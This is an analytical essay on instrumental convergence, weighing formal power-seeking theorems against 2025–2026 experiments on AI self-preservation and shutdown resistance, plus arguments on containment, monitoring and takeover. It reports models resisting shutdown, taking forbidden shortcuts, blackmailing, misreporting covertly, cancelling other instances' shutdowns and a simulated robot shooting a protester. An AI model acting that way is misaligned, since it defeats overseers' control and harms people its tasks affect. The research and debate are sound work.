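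Suppose developers give 99% of their systems goals that make them accept shutdown, and the other 1% end up with rewards shuffled among a hundred outcomes, only one of which is shutdown. Staying on is best for 99% of shuffled goals, but only about 1% of all the systems will resist shutdown. If developers succeed only half the time, about half will resist. So even if staying on is best for nearly all possible goals, the share of agents that resist shutdown could be almost anything, depending on how reliable training is.

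The strongest reply from defenders addresses a different weakness, which is that real AI systems are rarely optimal, so a theorem about optimal policies might not apply to them. Turner and Tadepalli show that the argument can rely on retargetability instead of optimality. A way of making decisions is *retargetable* if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

For example, a decision rule with a six-setting dial could choose death at one setting and survival at the other five without maximizing anything. The result doesn't apply to a rule that always chooses death, because that rule isn't retargetable.

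Turner and Tadepalli also use the video game Montezuma's Revenge to argue that better training methods are more retargetable. DQN, an early learning algorithm, couldn't find its way out of the first room under any of the reward functions they consider, so changing the rewards could not redirect it. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, can explore much more of the game, so different rewards can send it to different places. They speculate that sufficiently capable training methods will eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world under most reward settings.

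This explains why the absence of such behaviour in weak systems would not be very reassuring. It also makes the result apply to many more kinds of agent. But "most" still refers to settings, and an engineer who always chooses the same setting will get the same result every time. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their theorems don't prove anyone will build power-seeking AI, and that the results are no cause for concern if the system is aligned with human interests.

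An older theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), deals more directly with resources. They imagined a universe divided into regions and an agent that wants to maximize the total value it sees in all of them. As Thorstad describes the result, the agent will not mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and will prefer to do so if the resources would achieve more elsewhere. This is much closer to what critics ask for, since humanity could live in a drained region. But the danger comes from the agent's indifference to that region, and the theorem doesn't establish how many AI systems will be indifferent to people.

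Thorstad also thinks such models make agents too clever, since they can outwit all of humanity, and too foolish, since they can't grasp why they shouldn't. Bostrom would reply that understanding a moral reason doesn't make an agent care about it. Thorstad agrees that understanding and caring differ, but says that anyone who predicts that a superintelligence won't care must argue for that too.

### An agent with random desires

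*Instrumental Divergence* grants the defenders a great deal. Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from the space of all possible desires. How strongly Sia likes a possible world follows a symmetric probability distribution with the same average for every world, and it carries no information about how strongly Sia likes other worlds. Sia chooses the option with the highest expected value.

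Gallow proves that, in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer option A to option B as the reverse, whatever the two options are. With n options, Sia chooses each one at least 1/2^(n−1) of the time. With three options, that is at least 25% each, so Sia can't choose any of them more than half the time. This rules out near-universal behaviour when there are three options, but the maximum share for any one option rises quickly as the number of options grows.

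The second result depends on an assumption that the power-seeking theorems don't make. Gallow supposes that different actions always lead to different worlds, because Sia might care about the action itself. An agent that loves calculating pi might dislike interrupting its work to conquer anyone, even if conquest would let it calculate more digits later.

Some biases appear when Sia makes several decisions in a row. Suppose Sia is offered a hundred prizes, one per day, and the game ends when it takes one. If every plan is equally likely to be the best, Sia waits on the first day 99% of the time, because only one plan in a hundred takes the first prize. The figure is the same for staying on when there are 99 other outcomes. Gallow's approach can therefore also produce near-universal behaviour in some situations.

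But an agent that prefers more choices may still risk its survival. In an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow imagines a Sia that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more decisions than the safe option, so a randomly motivated Sia that sticks to its plans will probably play.

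Gallow also finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, and that it often tends to preserve its desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that it is certain to choose the second prize. If it values the three resulting worlds independently and in the same random way, then two thirds of the time its favourite will be one of the two in which it keeps its desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this item on Bostrom's list, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

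Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, improving technology or surviving, and stresses that one choice can be more likely than another without being likely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

A reader who commented on the draft thought that Gallow was wrong to compare complete plans, because instrumental convergence is about the first step. If 99 of a hundred plans begin with improving technology, and any two plans are equally likely to appeal to Sia, as Gallow proves they can be, then Sia will still improve its technology first 99% of the time.

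Gallow answered that two biases compete in such cases. There may be more plans that begin by gaining power, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and it is hard to know which bias is stronger. This seems right, but it concedes that whether random desires lead to power-seeking depends on the situation, and Gallow's result about pairs of plans can't rule out power-seeking.

### When agents can agree about power

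Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis. Like Gallow, Tarsney uses an agent with random goals to represent our ignorance of what goals real AI systems will have, without claiming that those goals will be random. An agent's power depends on the range of *lotteries* open to it, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence. An agent with random goals might be at least as likely to choose more power as less, more likely to choose more, or practically certain to choose more.

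The strongest form of instrumental convergence holds when the more powerful position improves on the weaker one in every direction, so that whatever an agent could achieve in the weaker position, it could do a little better in the stronger one. Unrestricted extra money or computing power might come close. Tarsney proves that when the improvement is in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose more power, so the claim is nearly universal. If the stronger position only adds options to those in the weaker one, a random agent is more likely to choose it but not certain to.

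Gallow had objected that such results are trivial, because abilities are always worth having if they have no drawbacks, and the same is true of birthday candles. Tarsney replies that an agent which strictly prefers the more powerful position will also accept some sacrifice or risk to reach it. The results also cover survival, at least roughly, because an agent that stays alive can still do nothing, which affects the world much as dying would.

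Much of the disagreement about survival comes from that last step. Tarsney treats living and doing nothing as the same outcome as dying, and calls this a modest idealization. Gallow allows Sia to care about the difference. Tarsney's version is closer to the truth if AI systems care only about their effects on the world, and Gallow's is closer if they also care about how they act, for example because their training made them dislike resisting people. Tarsney agrees that a strong enough aversion to seeking power would rule out the claim that every agent pursues power.

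A larger limitation is that most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. It can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that dreads a single outcome and is happy with the rest will choose the first option, because the second leaves an 8% chance of the outcome it dreads. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%.

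Neither option gives more power in a sense both agents would recognise. Tarsney proves more generally that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose unless we know something about where their goals come from. So convergence can be real without letting us predict what an agent will do.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Nearly every agent would like to have that, which removes the difficulty of ranking. But trying to get it still has drawbacks and risks. Suppose that absolute power is worth 1 to an agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. An agent whose prospects are worth 0.95 if it leaves things alone should try only if its chance of success is above 95%. An agent whose prospects are worth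 0.1 should try if its chance is above 10%. If the chance of success is 50%, only the second agent will try, even though both would like absolute power.

If future AI systems instead live among many others of similar strength, as people do now, none of them can expect anything like absolute power. Seeking more power would be dangerous and would rule out some attractive alternatives, such as a quiet life. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may then be of relatively little help in predicting how they will behave.

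An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. In a group of friends so deferential that they will accept any pizza topping one of them suggests, every member has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney finds it plausible that power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way, but leaves open when gaining power requires taking it from others.

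Tarsney adds that the exact probabilities in one sense don't matter, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is already more than enough to worry about. That concern holds even if many possible agents wouldn't seek power. But the 50% has to apply to the agent that somebody actually builds, and a calculation with random goals can't provide that figure unless training leaves the agent's goals close to random.

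## How much AI models differ when tested for self-preservation and power-seeking

Researchers who test companies' AI models try to measure each model's *propensity* for a behaviour, meaning how often it does something when it could do otherwise, rather than whether it can do it. If nearly all capable systems seek power, models from different developers should behave much alike in these tests.

### Shortcuts at work

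In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-style tasks on a computer. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The model can scale down services and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is overriding a maintenance stop or tampering with the planned shutdown of the machine the model is using. Each task had eight variants, which changed factors such as whether anyone was watching, how much was at stake and whether the permitted route worked. Each model attempted every variant three times, making 168 runs per model and 1,680 in total.

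The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1% of the total. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they accounted for 66.3% of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, and no other model exceeded 6.5%. Three of the seven tasks produced 84.9% of the cases, but the Gemini models had a higher rate than the other eight models in every task.

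Blocking the permitted route had the largest effect, raising shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. When the cloud team was still 500 credits short after every permitted step, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 transferred the credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Telling models that success was critical made no difference. When the policy allowed the shortcut, models took it in about 8% of runs if it would help and 0.5% if it wouldn't. They therefore took the shortcut more often when it was useful, which is consistent with the argument for instrumental convergence.

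A strength of this test is that it records actions, but it doesn't show the reasons for them. It also counts some behaviour that has little to do with seeking power, such as breaching policy by borrowing another team's credits to finish an employer's project. The 5.1% rate also depends on the mix of variants. The reported differences imply that about 18 of the 86 cases came from variants in which the policy permitted the shortcut. Where the policy forbade it and the permitted route worked, the rate was only about 2%.

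### One upgrade, two verdicts

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios in which a company compares its current AI system with a replacement that scores slightly better on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once in the role of the current system and once as the replacement. A model's *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which it recommended keeping the current system when in that role and switching to the replacement when in the other.

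Migliarini and colleagues asked 23 models whether an AI system should be replaced, casting each model both as the current system and as the replacement. The rate at which models reversed their verdict to favour their own role ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4, and 13 models were above 40%. Chance can't explain this, because random answers would produce reversals for and against the model's own role equally often, at 25% each, and reversals against it were extremely rare. When models compared the two systems as outsiders, their verdicts mostly matched the ones they gave as the replacement, so the bias seems to come mainly from the current system resisting replacement. It was strongest when the replacement was only a small improvement.

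However, nothing happened to a model that recommended its own replacement. A model that has to speak as the current system may also just argue for the side it was given. A low self-preservation rate isn't always a sign of good judgement either, because the rate can't distinguish a model that weighs the evidence from one that accepts any replacement. When Migliarini and colleagues used real products and their published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly any rival as its replacement, including some with worse scores.

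The two tests also rank developers differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash's self-preservation rate of 26.7% was lower than most models', but later Gemini models took the most shortcuts. GPT-5.2 Chat's rate of 61.3% was one of the higher ones, but GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts. The tests used different model versions, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the tests.

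### Shutdown and unclear instructions

In the best-known shutdown experiments, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reports that Claude and Gemini models almost always complied in an earlier round.

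When the user told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Thorstad concludes that one of the thirteen models accounts for most of the problem, and that the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were trying to reconcile two conflicting orders. The user had told them to finish the problems, and shutting down would prevent that. In a similar set-up without advance warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in only 7% of runs. It often tried to save or submit its work first. A warning that it should allow the shutdown raised immediate compliance to 84%. When the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 runs, and in another 1,000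 in which the researchers said they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. The same instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini. In a small replication for a BlueDot project sprint, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with the clearer ones.

One reader replied that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what instrumental convergence predicts, and that clear instructions merely outweighed the incentive. One of the researchers answered that the results fit a narrow kind of convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the model's current task. The results provide no evidence that training has given models a general tendency to preserve themselves.

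Instrumental convergence does not require a survival instinct. But if one clear paragraph can remove self-preserving behaviour, the fact that staying on is useful is a fairly weak guide to what these models will do.

### How quickly a propensity can change

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models in 6,944 conversations. In each, a simulated person gives the model a decision about its own future. For example, a hospital's AI system has to report that its own dose checks are faulty, knowing that the report will get it deactivated. The models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of conversations, and in 70% of those, the person did not get the outcome they needed.

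Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, at 64%, and its newer Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%. Among Anthropic's small Haiku models, the newer one had the higher rate. Claude Haiku 5.5 came second, at 61%, and Haiku 4.5 came tenth. Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model from the same generation as Haiku 5.5, had one of the lowest rates.

Models with equal rates can behave very differently, because Zhang and colleagues count anything from hesitation to sabotage. Haiku 5.5 mostly stalled, and in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, which is sometimes sensible. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 55% of its cases, for example by misreporting what it had done, and interfered directly with the process in 46%. Models also protected an ordinary piece of software from a cost cut at least as often as they protected themselves from one.

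Other tests have found similar swings between successive models. Migliarini and colleagues measured self-preservation rates of 31.8% for GPT-5 Chat, 20.3% for GPT-5.1 Chat and 61.3% for GPT-5.2 Chat. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested models controlling a simulated delivery robot with a gun. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester blocking the entrance, then continued the delivery. OpenAI's newer Astra 6.2 never shot anyone, and neither did Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2.

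Developers can also deliberately change how likely a model is to misbehave. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could use the affair as blackmail. Chin reports that extra training, partly on stories about well-behaved AI, cut Claude's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and that more recent Claude models are at or near zero. Training that removes one behaviour may leave related ones in place, since Anthropic's researchers still found other worrying behaviour in high-stakes tests, such as secretly tampering with code.

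A propensity can rise and fall during a single model's training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model. RLVR is reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Before RLVR began, an AI judge found reasoning in favour of things like evading shutdown or deceiving people in 25.0% of the model's responses to 76 prompts. This rose to 46.1% after 200 steps, then fell to 11.8% in the final version. Testing only the first version and the one at step 200 would have suggested that RLVR makes models more inclined to seek power. The percentages are rough, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69% of verdicts on average, and they cover only what the model wrote, not its actions.

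### What a clean record leaves open

A model that took no shortcuts in 168 runs could still, by the rule of three, take them in nearly 1.8% of runs, or about 18,000 times in a million. A model with a true rate of 1% would have an 18% chance of taking none in 168 runs. So the results show that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 differ from the two Gemini models, but not that they never take shortcuts.

Even the 1.8% limit holds only if the runs were independent and resembled real use. The 168 runs were three attempts at each of 56 set-ups. If a model does much the same thing on each attempt at a set-up, the runs are closer to 56 independent cases, and the limit rises to about 5%. If only the seven tasks count as independent, up to 35% of similar tasks could still bring out a shortcut. In the simulated robot test, if Astra 6.2 also had 30 runs with the protester, its true rate could be as high as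 9.5% despite its clean record.

Successive models can differ so much that a developer can't assume one model's clean test results apply to the next. Each new version needs its own tests, and small clean samples from different versions can't be treated as one large sample.

Companies run many copies of a few models, so variety among ten tested models doesn't imply the same variety among the agents in use. In conditions like those of the office test, a million runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro would produce about 167,000 shortcuts, while a million runs of GPT-5.5 might produce between 0 and 18,000. The average over all ten models predicts neither figure. The total depends on which models people use most.

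Copies of the same model also don't behave independently. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues retested the two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced most of the shortcuts, this time with the permitted route blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles instead reduced this to 4 of 18. Even if copies rarely misbehave in ordinary work, most of them might therefore misbehave at the same time if one fault blocked the permitted route for all of them. This dependence also helps developers, because one better instruction can reach every copy.

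Copies may also protect one another. Zhang and colleagues sometimes asked a model to shut down a related agent, such as its own assistant or another instance of itself. In 70% of the cases where the model resisted, it intervened directly, for example by cancelling the shutdown.

### Models that suspect a test

Two models with the same propensity could get different results if one recognises tests more often and behaves better when it does, so some of the measured differences may not come from propensity.

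The evidence is mixed on how much it matters if models suspect they are being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, and in ten of those the model took no shortcut. But a model can suspect a test without writing that down. In SurvAIval, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B called the situation a probable test in their recorded reasoning in 95% and 98% of conversations, yet still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48%. Telling models that they were in an evaluation lowered the self-preservation rate only from 68% to 60%.

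Migliarini and colleagues found a larger drop in one reasoning model, from 33.2% to 19.7%, when they added the words "This is an evaluation". However, that model's rate varied by about 15 points between repeated runs, so the drop may be partly noise. The rate for the version without extended reasoning hardly changed.

Suspecting that a shutdown isn't real can also make a model look worse. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reasoned that the real puzzle might be to finish the maths problems despite the shutdown. This reasoning appeared in 89% of the runs in which the model had advance warning but didn't comply at once. A model that treats the shutdown as part of a game may resist it more than if it thought the shutdown was real.

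Researchers can test models during ordinary work instead of depending on a few artificial stories that a model might recognise as tests. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts a shutdown request into a model's existing work session, such as a coding task, and gives the model a tool for checking that the request is genuine. The method can turn any such session into a test.

### Whether more capable models will converge

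Today's models are strong evidence against instrumental convergence if it means that nearly every capable system will resist shutdown or gather resources whenever doing so would help it. The ten models in the office test took the shortcut in fewer than one run in five, even when the permitted route was blocked.

The results fit a weaker claim much better: most models will do such things occasionally, when the incentive is strong and the instructions leave room for them. Most of the ten office models took a shortcut at least once. All 15 models in SurvAIval showed some self-preservation when a person asked them to give up access or computing power, and they did so in 69% of those conversations overall. The tendency is widespread, but its strength varies greatly between models and situations.

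People who expect convergence can reply that the theory concerns far more capable systems. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and found that the evidence for self-preservation supported only a "weakly plausible" judgment. None of the studies did well on whether its findings would carry over to real use. The reviewers add that weak evidence about these systems does not limit what more capable ones might do. The tests also offered models only small gains, such as a finished job or a postponed shutdown, and nothing like the near-absolute power that, on Tarsney's account, almost every agent would want.

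So far, more capable models haven't been consistently more or less prone to self-preservation. In the maths experiment, the three most capable models resisted shutdown the most. But among the four models in Migliarini and colleagues' study that scored above 85% on a test of graduate-level science, self-preservation rates ranged from 20.3% to 77.7%. In SurvAIval, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, all recent models from different developers, had the three lowest rates.

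Those three low rates could be an early sign of convergence on *good* behaviour, or of training that three companies happened to get right this year. Evidence for the convergence that Bostrom and Omohundro predicted would be rates that rise with capability and gaps between developers that shrink, even when instructions are clear and the developers have tried to train the behaviour away. At present, models from the same company can differ as much as models from different companies, since Google made both the model with the highest rate in SurvAIval and the one with the lowest.

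## When one dangerous agent is enough

The tests show that AI models differ too much for anyone to predict that nearly all of them will seek power. But the results are consistent with the weaker prediction that *some* model will, since one model's avoidance of forbidden shortcuts doesn't change the fact that another took them. On this view, differences between models increase the risk, because a varied group is more likely to include a dangerous member.

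If one dangerous agent is enough to cause the harm, the reassuring claims are the ones that need nearly all agents to behave alike, such as "every system will be safe" or "nobody will build it." Suppose a thousand AI systems each have an independent 0.5% chance of seeking power in a harmful way. There is a 99.3% chance that at least one will, so predicting that none will is badly wrong, as is predicting that most will.

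### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a general problem. If any one of several agents can take an action alone, and each relies on its own judgment of whether the action would do good, the action will happen too often.

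Suppose the action is harmful and each agent has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. With N agents, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 23% for five agents and 92% for fifty.

Bostrom and colleagues model each agent's estimate as the true value of the action plus a random error, and an agent acts if its estimate is above zero. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, each agent has a 16% chance of acting. The chance that at least one acts is then about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. None of these agents is selfish or biased, and their average estimate is about right. But whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic agent, who in a large group is usually too optimistic. The same problem in auctions is called the *winner's curse*, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

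The curse depends on agents making different mistakes. If all fifty agents rely on a single report that has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that somebody acts stays at 5%.

Agents can also protect themselves by asking when their own decision would make a difference. Suppose five scientists must each decide alone whether to publish a discovery that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and each judges correctly 75% of the time. If the discovery is harmful and they all follow their own judgment, there is a 76% chance that at least one will publish it. But a scientist who favours publishing can reason that her choice matters only if the other four stay silent. If their silence means that all four judged the discovery harmful, the chance that it is beneficial is under 4%, so she should stay silent too.

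If everyone always stayed silent, though, she could learn nothing from their silence about what they thought, and she should go back to trusting her own judgment. The consistent policy is for each scientist who favours publishing to do so about 43% of the time. The chance that somebody publishes a harmful discovery then falls from 76% to 43%, but the group also withholds 14% of beneficial discoveries. With fifty scientists, the chance of publishing a harmful discovery is still about 42%, whereas fifty who trusted their own judgment would be practically certain to publish it. A majority vote among the original five would be wrong about 10% of the time.

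Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing information, correcting for the curse or deferring to the group. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest agent decide, would remove the bias towards acting. But these remedies work only if nearly everyone adopts them. If 45 of 50 scientists stay silent and the other five follow their own judgment, the chance of publishing a harmful discovery is back to 76%.

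One agent can also be enough to do good. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admit in an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013) that deferring to the group would apparently have required Galileo to obey the Church. They suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, or that earlier societies were so hostile to dissent that the curse partly offset this hostility.

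A mistake by one agent also does less harm if somebody else can catch it later. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because many later stages of drug development can catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says that all three apply to future AI.

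### A few destructive people

The unilateralist's curse can cause harm even if everyone means well, and some people don't. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines that physicists had discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. He thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city, out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity.

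The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes or solve global problems that require states to cooperate. People also have very different motives, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

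Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million wants to destroy civilization. That would be more than 8,000 people worldwide, even though more than 99.99% of humanity would not want to.

The number of destructive people needed to devastate civilization depends on the technology. Homemade nuclear bombs might do it only if hundreds of people used them, but a pathogen that could kill billions after one release would need only one person. Because the required number is uncertain, reducing the number of destructive people helps surprisingly little. Suppose there are 8,000 of them, and the number required is equally likely to be in the ones, the tens, the hundreds and so on. Halving the group to 4,000 then reduces the risk by only about 8%, because it helps only if the required number is between 4,000 and 8,000. Bostrom estimates a reduction of 5% or 10%.

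One in a million is a guess, though it doesn't seem a wild one. Bostrom points out that both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. But the argument also works only if enough destructive people can use the technology, and so far mass destruction has been too difficult for almost all of them.

Other dangers that Bostrom describes require many agents, or ordinary ones. If only one in a million leaders who could launch a nuclear first strike would do so, it wouldn't be very alarming that a handful of them had the ability. The danger would come from incentives strong enough to tempt a normal leader. A far worse version of global warming would require many people to pollute.

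Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Such confidence requires believing either that no future technology will be both destructive enough and easy enough to use, or that some defence will always arrive in time.

Preventing such a disaster would also require measures that cover nearly everyone. Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software scans the feeds for signs of an attack. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. Bostrom deliberately says almost nothing about the drawbacks. An obvious one is that a single bad government in control of the cameras could do enormous harm.

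### What a rare power-seeking system would have to do

The power-seeking argument is much easier to reconcile with the test results if it says "some" instead of "most", as Carlsmith's fourth premise already does. But a model that resists shutdown in an experiment doesn't cause a catastrophe. For one exceptional system to be enough, three further things must be true:

- It is capable enough to do enormous damage, alone or with copies of itself.
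- It escapes correction, because its developers don't notice the problem or can't retrain it or shut it down in time.
- Other AI systems, and the people using them, fail to contain it.

Suppose there are a million systems and one in 10,000 seeks power on a large scale, so a hundred do. If 1% of those are capable enough, 10% of the capable ones escape correction, and 10% of those that escape can't be contained, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.01. If each percentage is ten times higher, the expected number is ten. So even someone who is sure that some systems will seek power can't conclude much about catastrophe without estimating those percentages.

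Those steps may also be related. A very capable system is probably better at hiding its aims, though its developers have more reason to watch it closely. Google DeepMind's researchers used clearer instructions to eliminate shutdown resistance in their experiment, but they had to notice it first.

### Whether other systems could contain it

If nearly every system sought power, few well-behaved ones would be left to stop the rest. The weaker claim is that only some would seek power, in which case the others might be able to stop them.

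In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a *superintelligence*, an AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task. In a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) replies that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that a superintelligence might have to overcome billions of people and billions of other capable AI agents. Cheap, fast models could monitor its messages and memory, and better security could stop it from stealing a copy of itself or getting into a biology lab.

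The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* expresses the hope that a variety of AIs would restrain one another, the way the US constitution's checks and balances are meant to work. This works best if no system is far ahead of the others. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) thinks a world of many AIs is more likely than one dominated by a single AI, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware is physically hard to scale up, and competitors are close together.

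Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would protect people. In an online supplement, *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, they argue that one AI might make a breakthrough and dominate the rest, or that several might jointly build a successor to pursue their combined goals. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds to check for honesty, which people couldn't do. AIs that respected each other's property wouldn't have to respect ours, just as a farmer can take a hen's eggs without worrying that his neighbours will think him a thief. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) raises a similar concern, that AIs could restrain one another while ruling over humans like an unchecked government.

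In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a thousand AIs with slightly different strange goals would be no help, because at least some of the AIs would have to want people to flourish.

If a few powerful, well-disposed AIs could protect us, the burden shifts back to the pessimists, whose conclusion then requires the near-universal claim that almost no AIs are like this. Yudkowsky and Soares defend that claim by arguing that nobody knows how to make *any* AI care about the right things. If they are right, that ignorance is a common cause that affects all thousand AIs at once. Kraus answers that giving AI systems the right goals may be easier than they think, and that even imperfect success might prevent widespread collusion. So they disagree about containment largely because they disagree about how reliably developers can shape AI systems' goals.

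Whether a well-behaved majority is enough also depends on how the dangerous system would cause harm. If it first has to gain more money and computing power than everyone else, 999 well-behaved systems have time to notice and outcompete it. If it only has to release one pathogen, the other systems have to stop every attempt, and outnumbering it helps much less.

The defenders may also share weaknesses. Suppose five monitoring systems each miss one dangerous act in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss only one act in 100,000. If their mistakes are as similar as those of Kohli's nine AI judges, the five are equivalent to about two independent monitors, and all of them miss closer to one act in a hundred. A monitor might also protect the system it watches, as some models did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Developers who want AI systems to police one another therefore have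 good reason to use monitors that differ from each other and from the system they watch.

### How a rare behaviour can become common

A rare behaviour may not stay rare if it helps an agent multiply. Suppose one AI system in a million copies itself without permission, and the ratio of such systems to the others grows by 10% in each round of copying. They would make up half the population after about 145 rounds, or after about 20 if the ratio doubled each round. "Almost no AI systems do this" could then be true at the start and false later, although no system had changed its behaviour. Expansionist civilizations could come to dominate a galaxy in the same way.

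A single exception can also disappear before it spreads. Suppose the number of successors each system leaves follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of 1 for ordinary systems and 1.1 for the exceptional kind. A line that starts from one exceptional system then dies out about 82% of the time. With ten such systems, there is an 86% chance that at least one line survives.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* raises the possibility that AIs will copy themselves into a rapidly growing population. Companies could also do the copying. They might prefer a model that takes forbidden shortcuts, because it finishes more jobs, and run more copies of it without knowing why it does so well. If they find out and object, they would run fewer copies. When a model reports a shortfall instead of breaking the rules, as GPT-5.5 did, some customers would count that as a failure, while others would pay extra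 for it.

Selection makes a rare behaviour more dangerous only if copies inherit it, it gives them an advantage, and people don't remove it faster than it spreads. The advantage also has to last. A system that exploits trusting partners, for example, may do worse once many systems do the same and potential partners have become suspicious.

### "If anyone builds it, everyone dies"

The best-known argument that one builder is enough is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), which claims that everyone on Earth will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. This argument doesn't require most companies to be reckless, because one laboratory could still build the superintelligence if 99 others stopped.

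But the claim is also near-universal, because it requires any superintelligence built this way to be lethal. A harmless one would refute it as stated. Yudkowsky and Soares support this part with a mechanism that would apply to every builder. A modern AI gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than from engineers writing it line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system has. They argue that any such system will probably develop strange goals, which it could pursue most efficiently without us.

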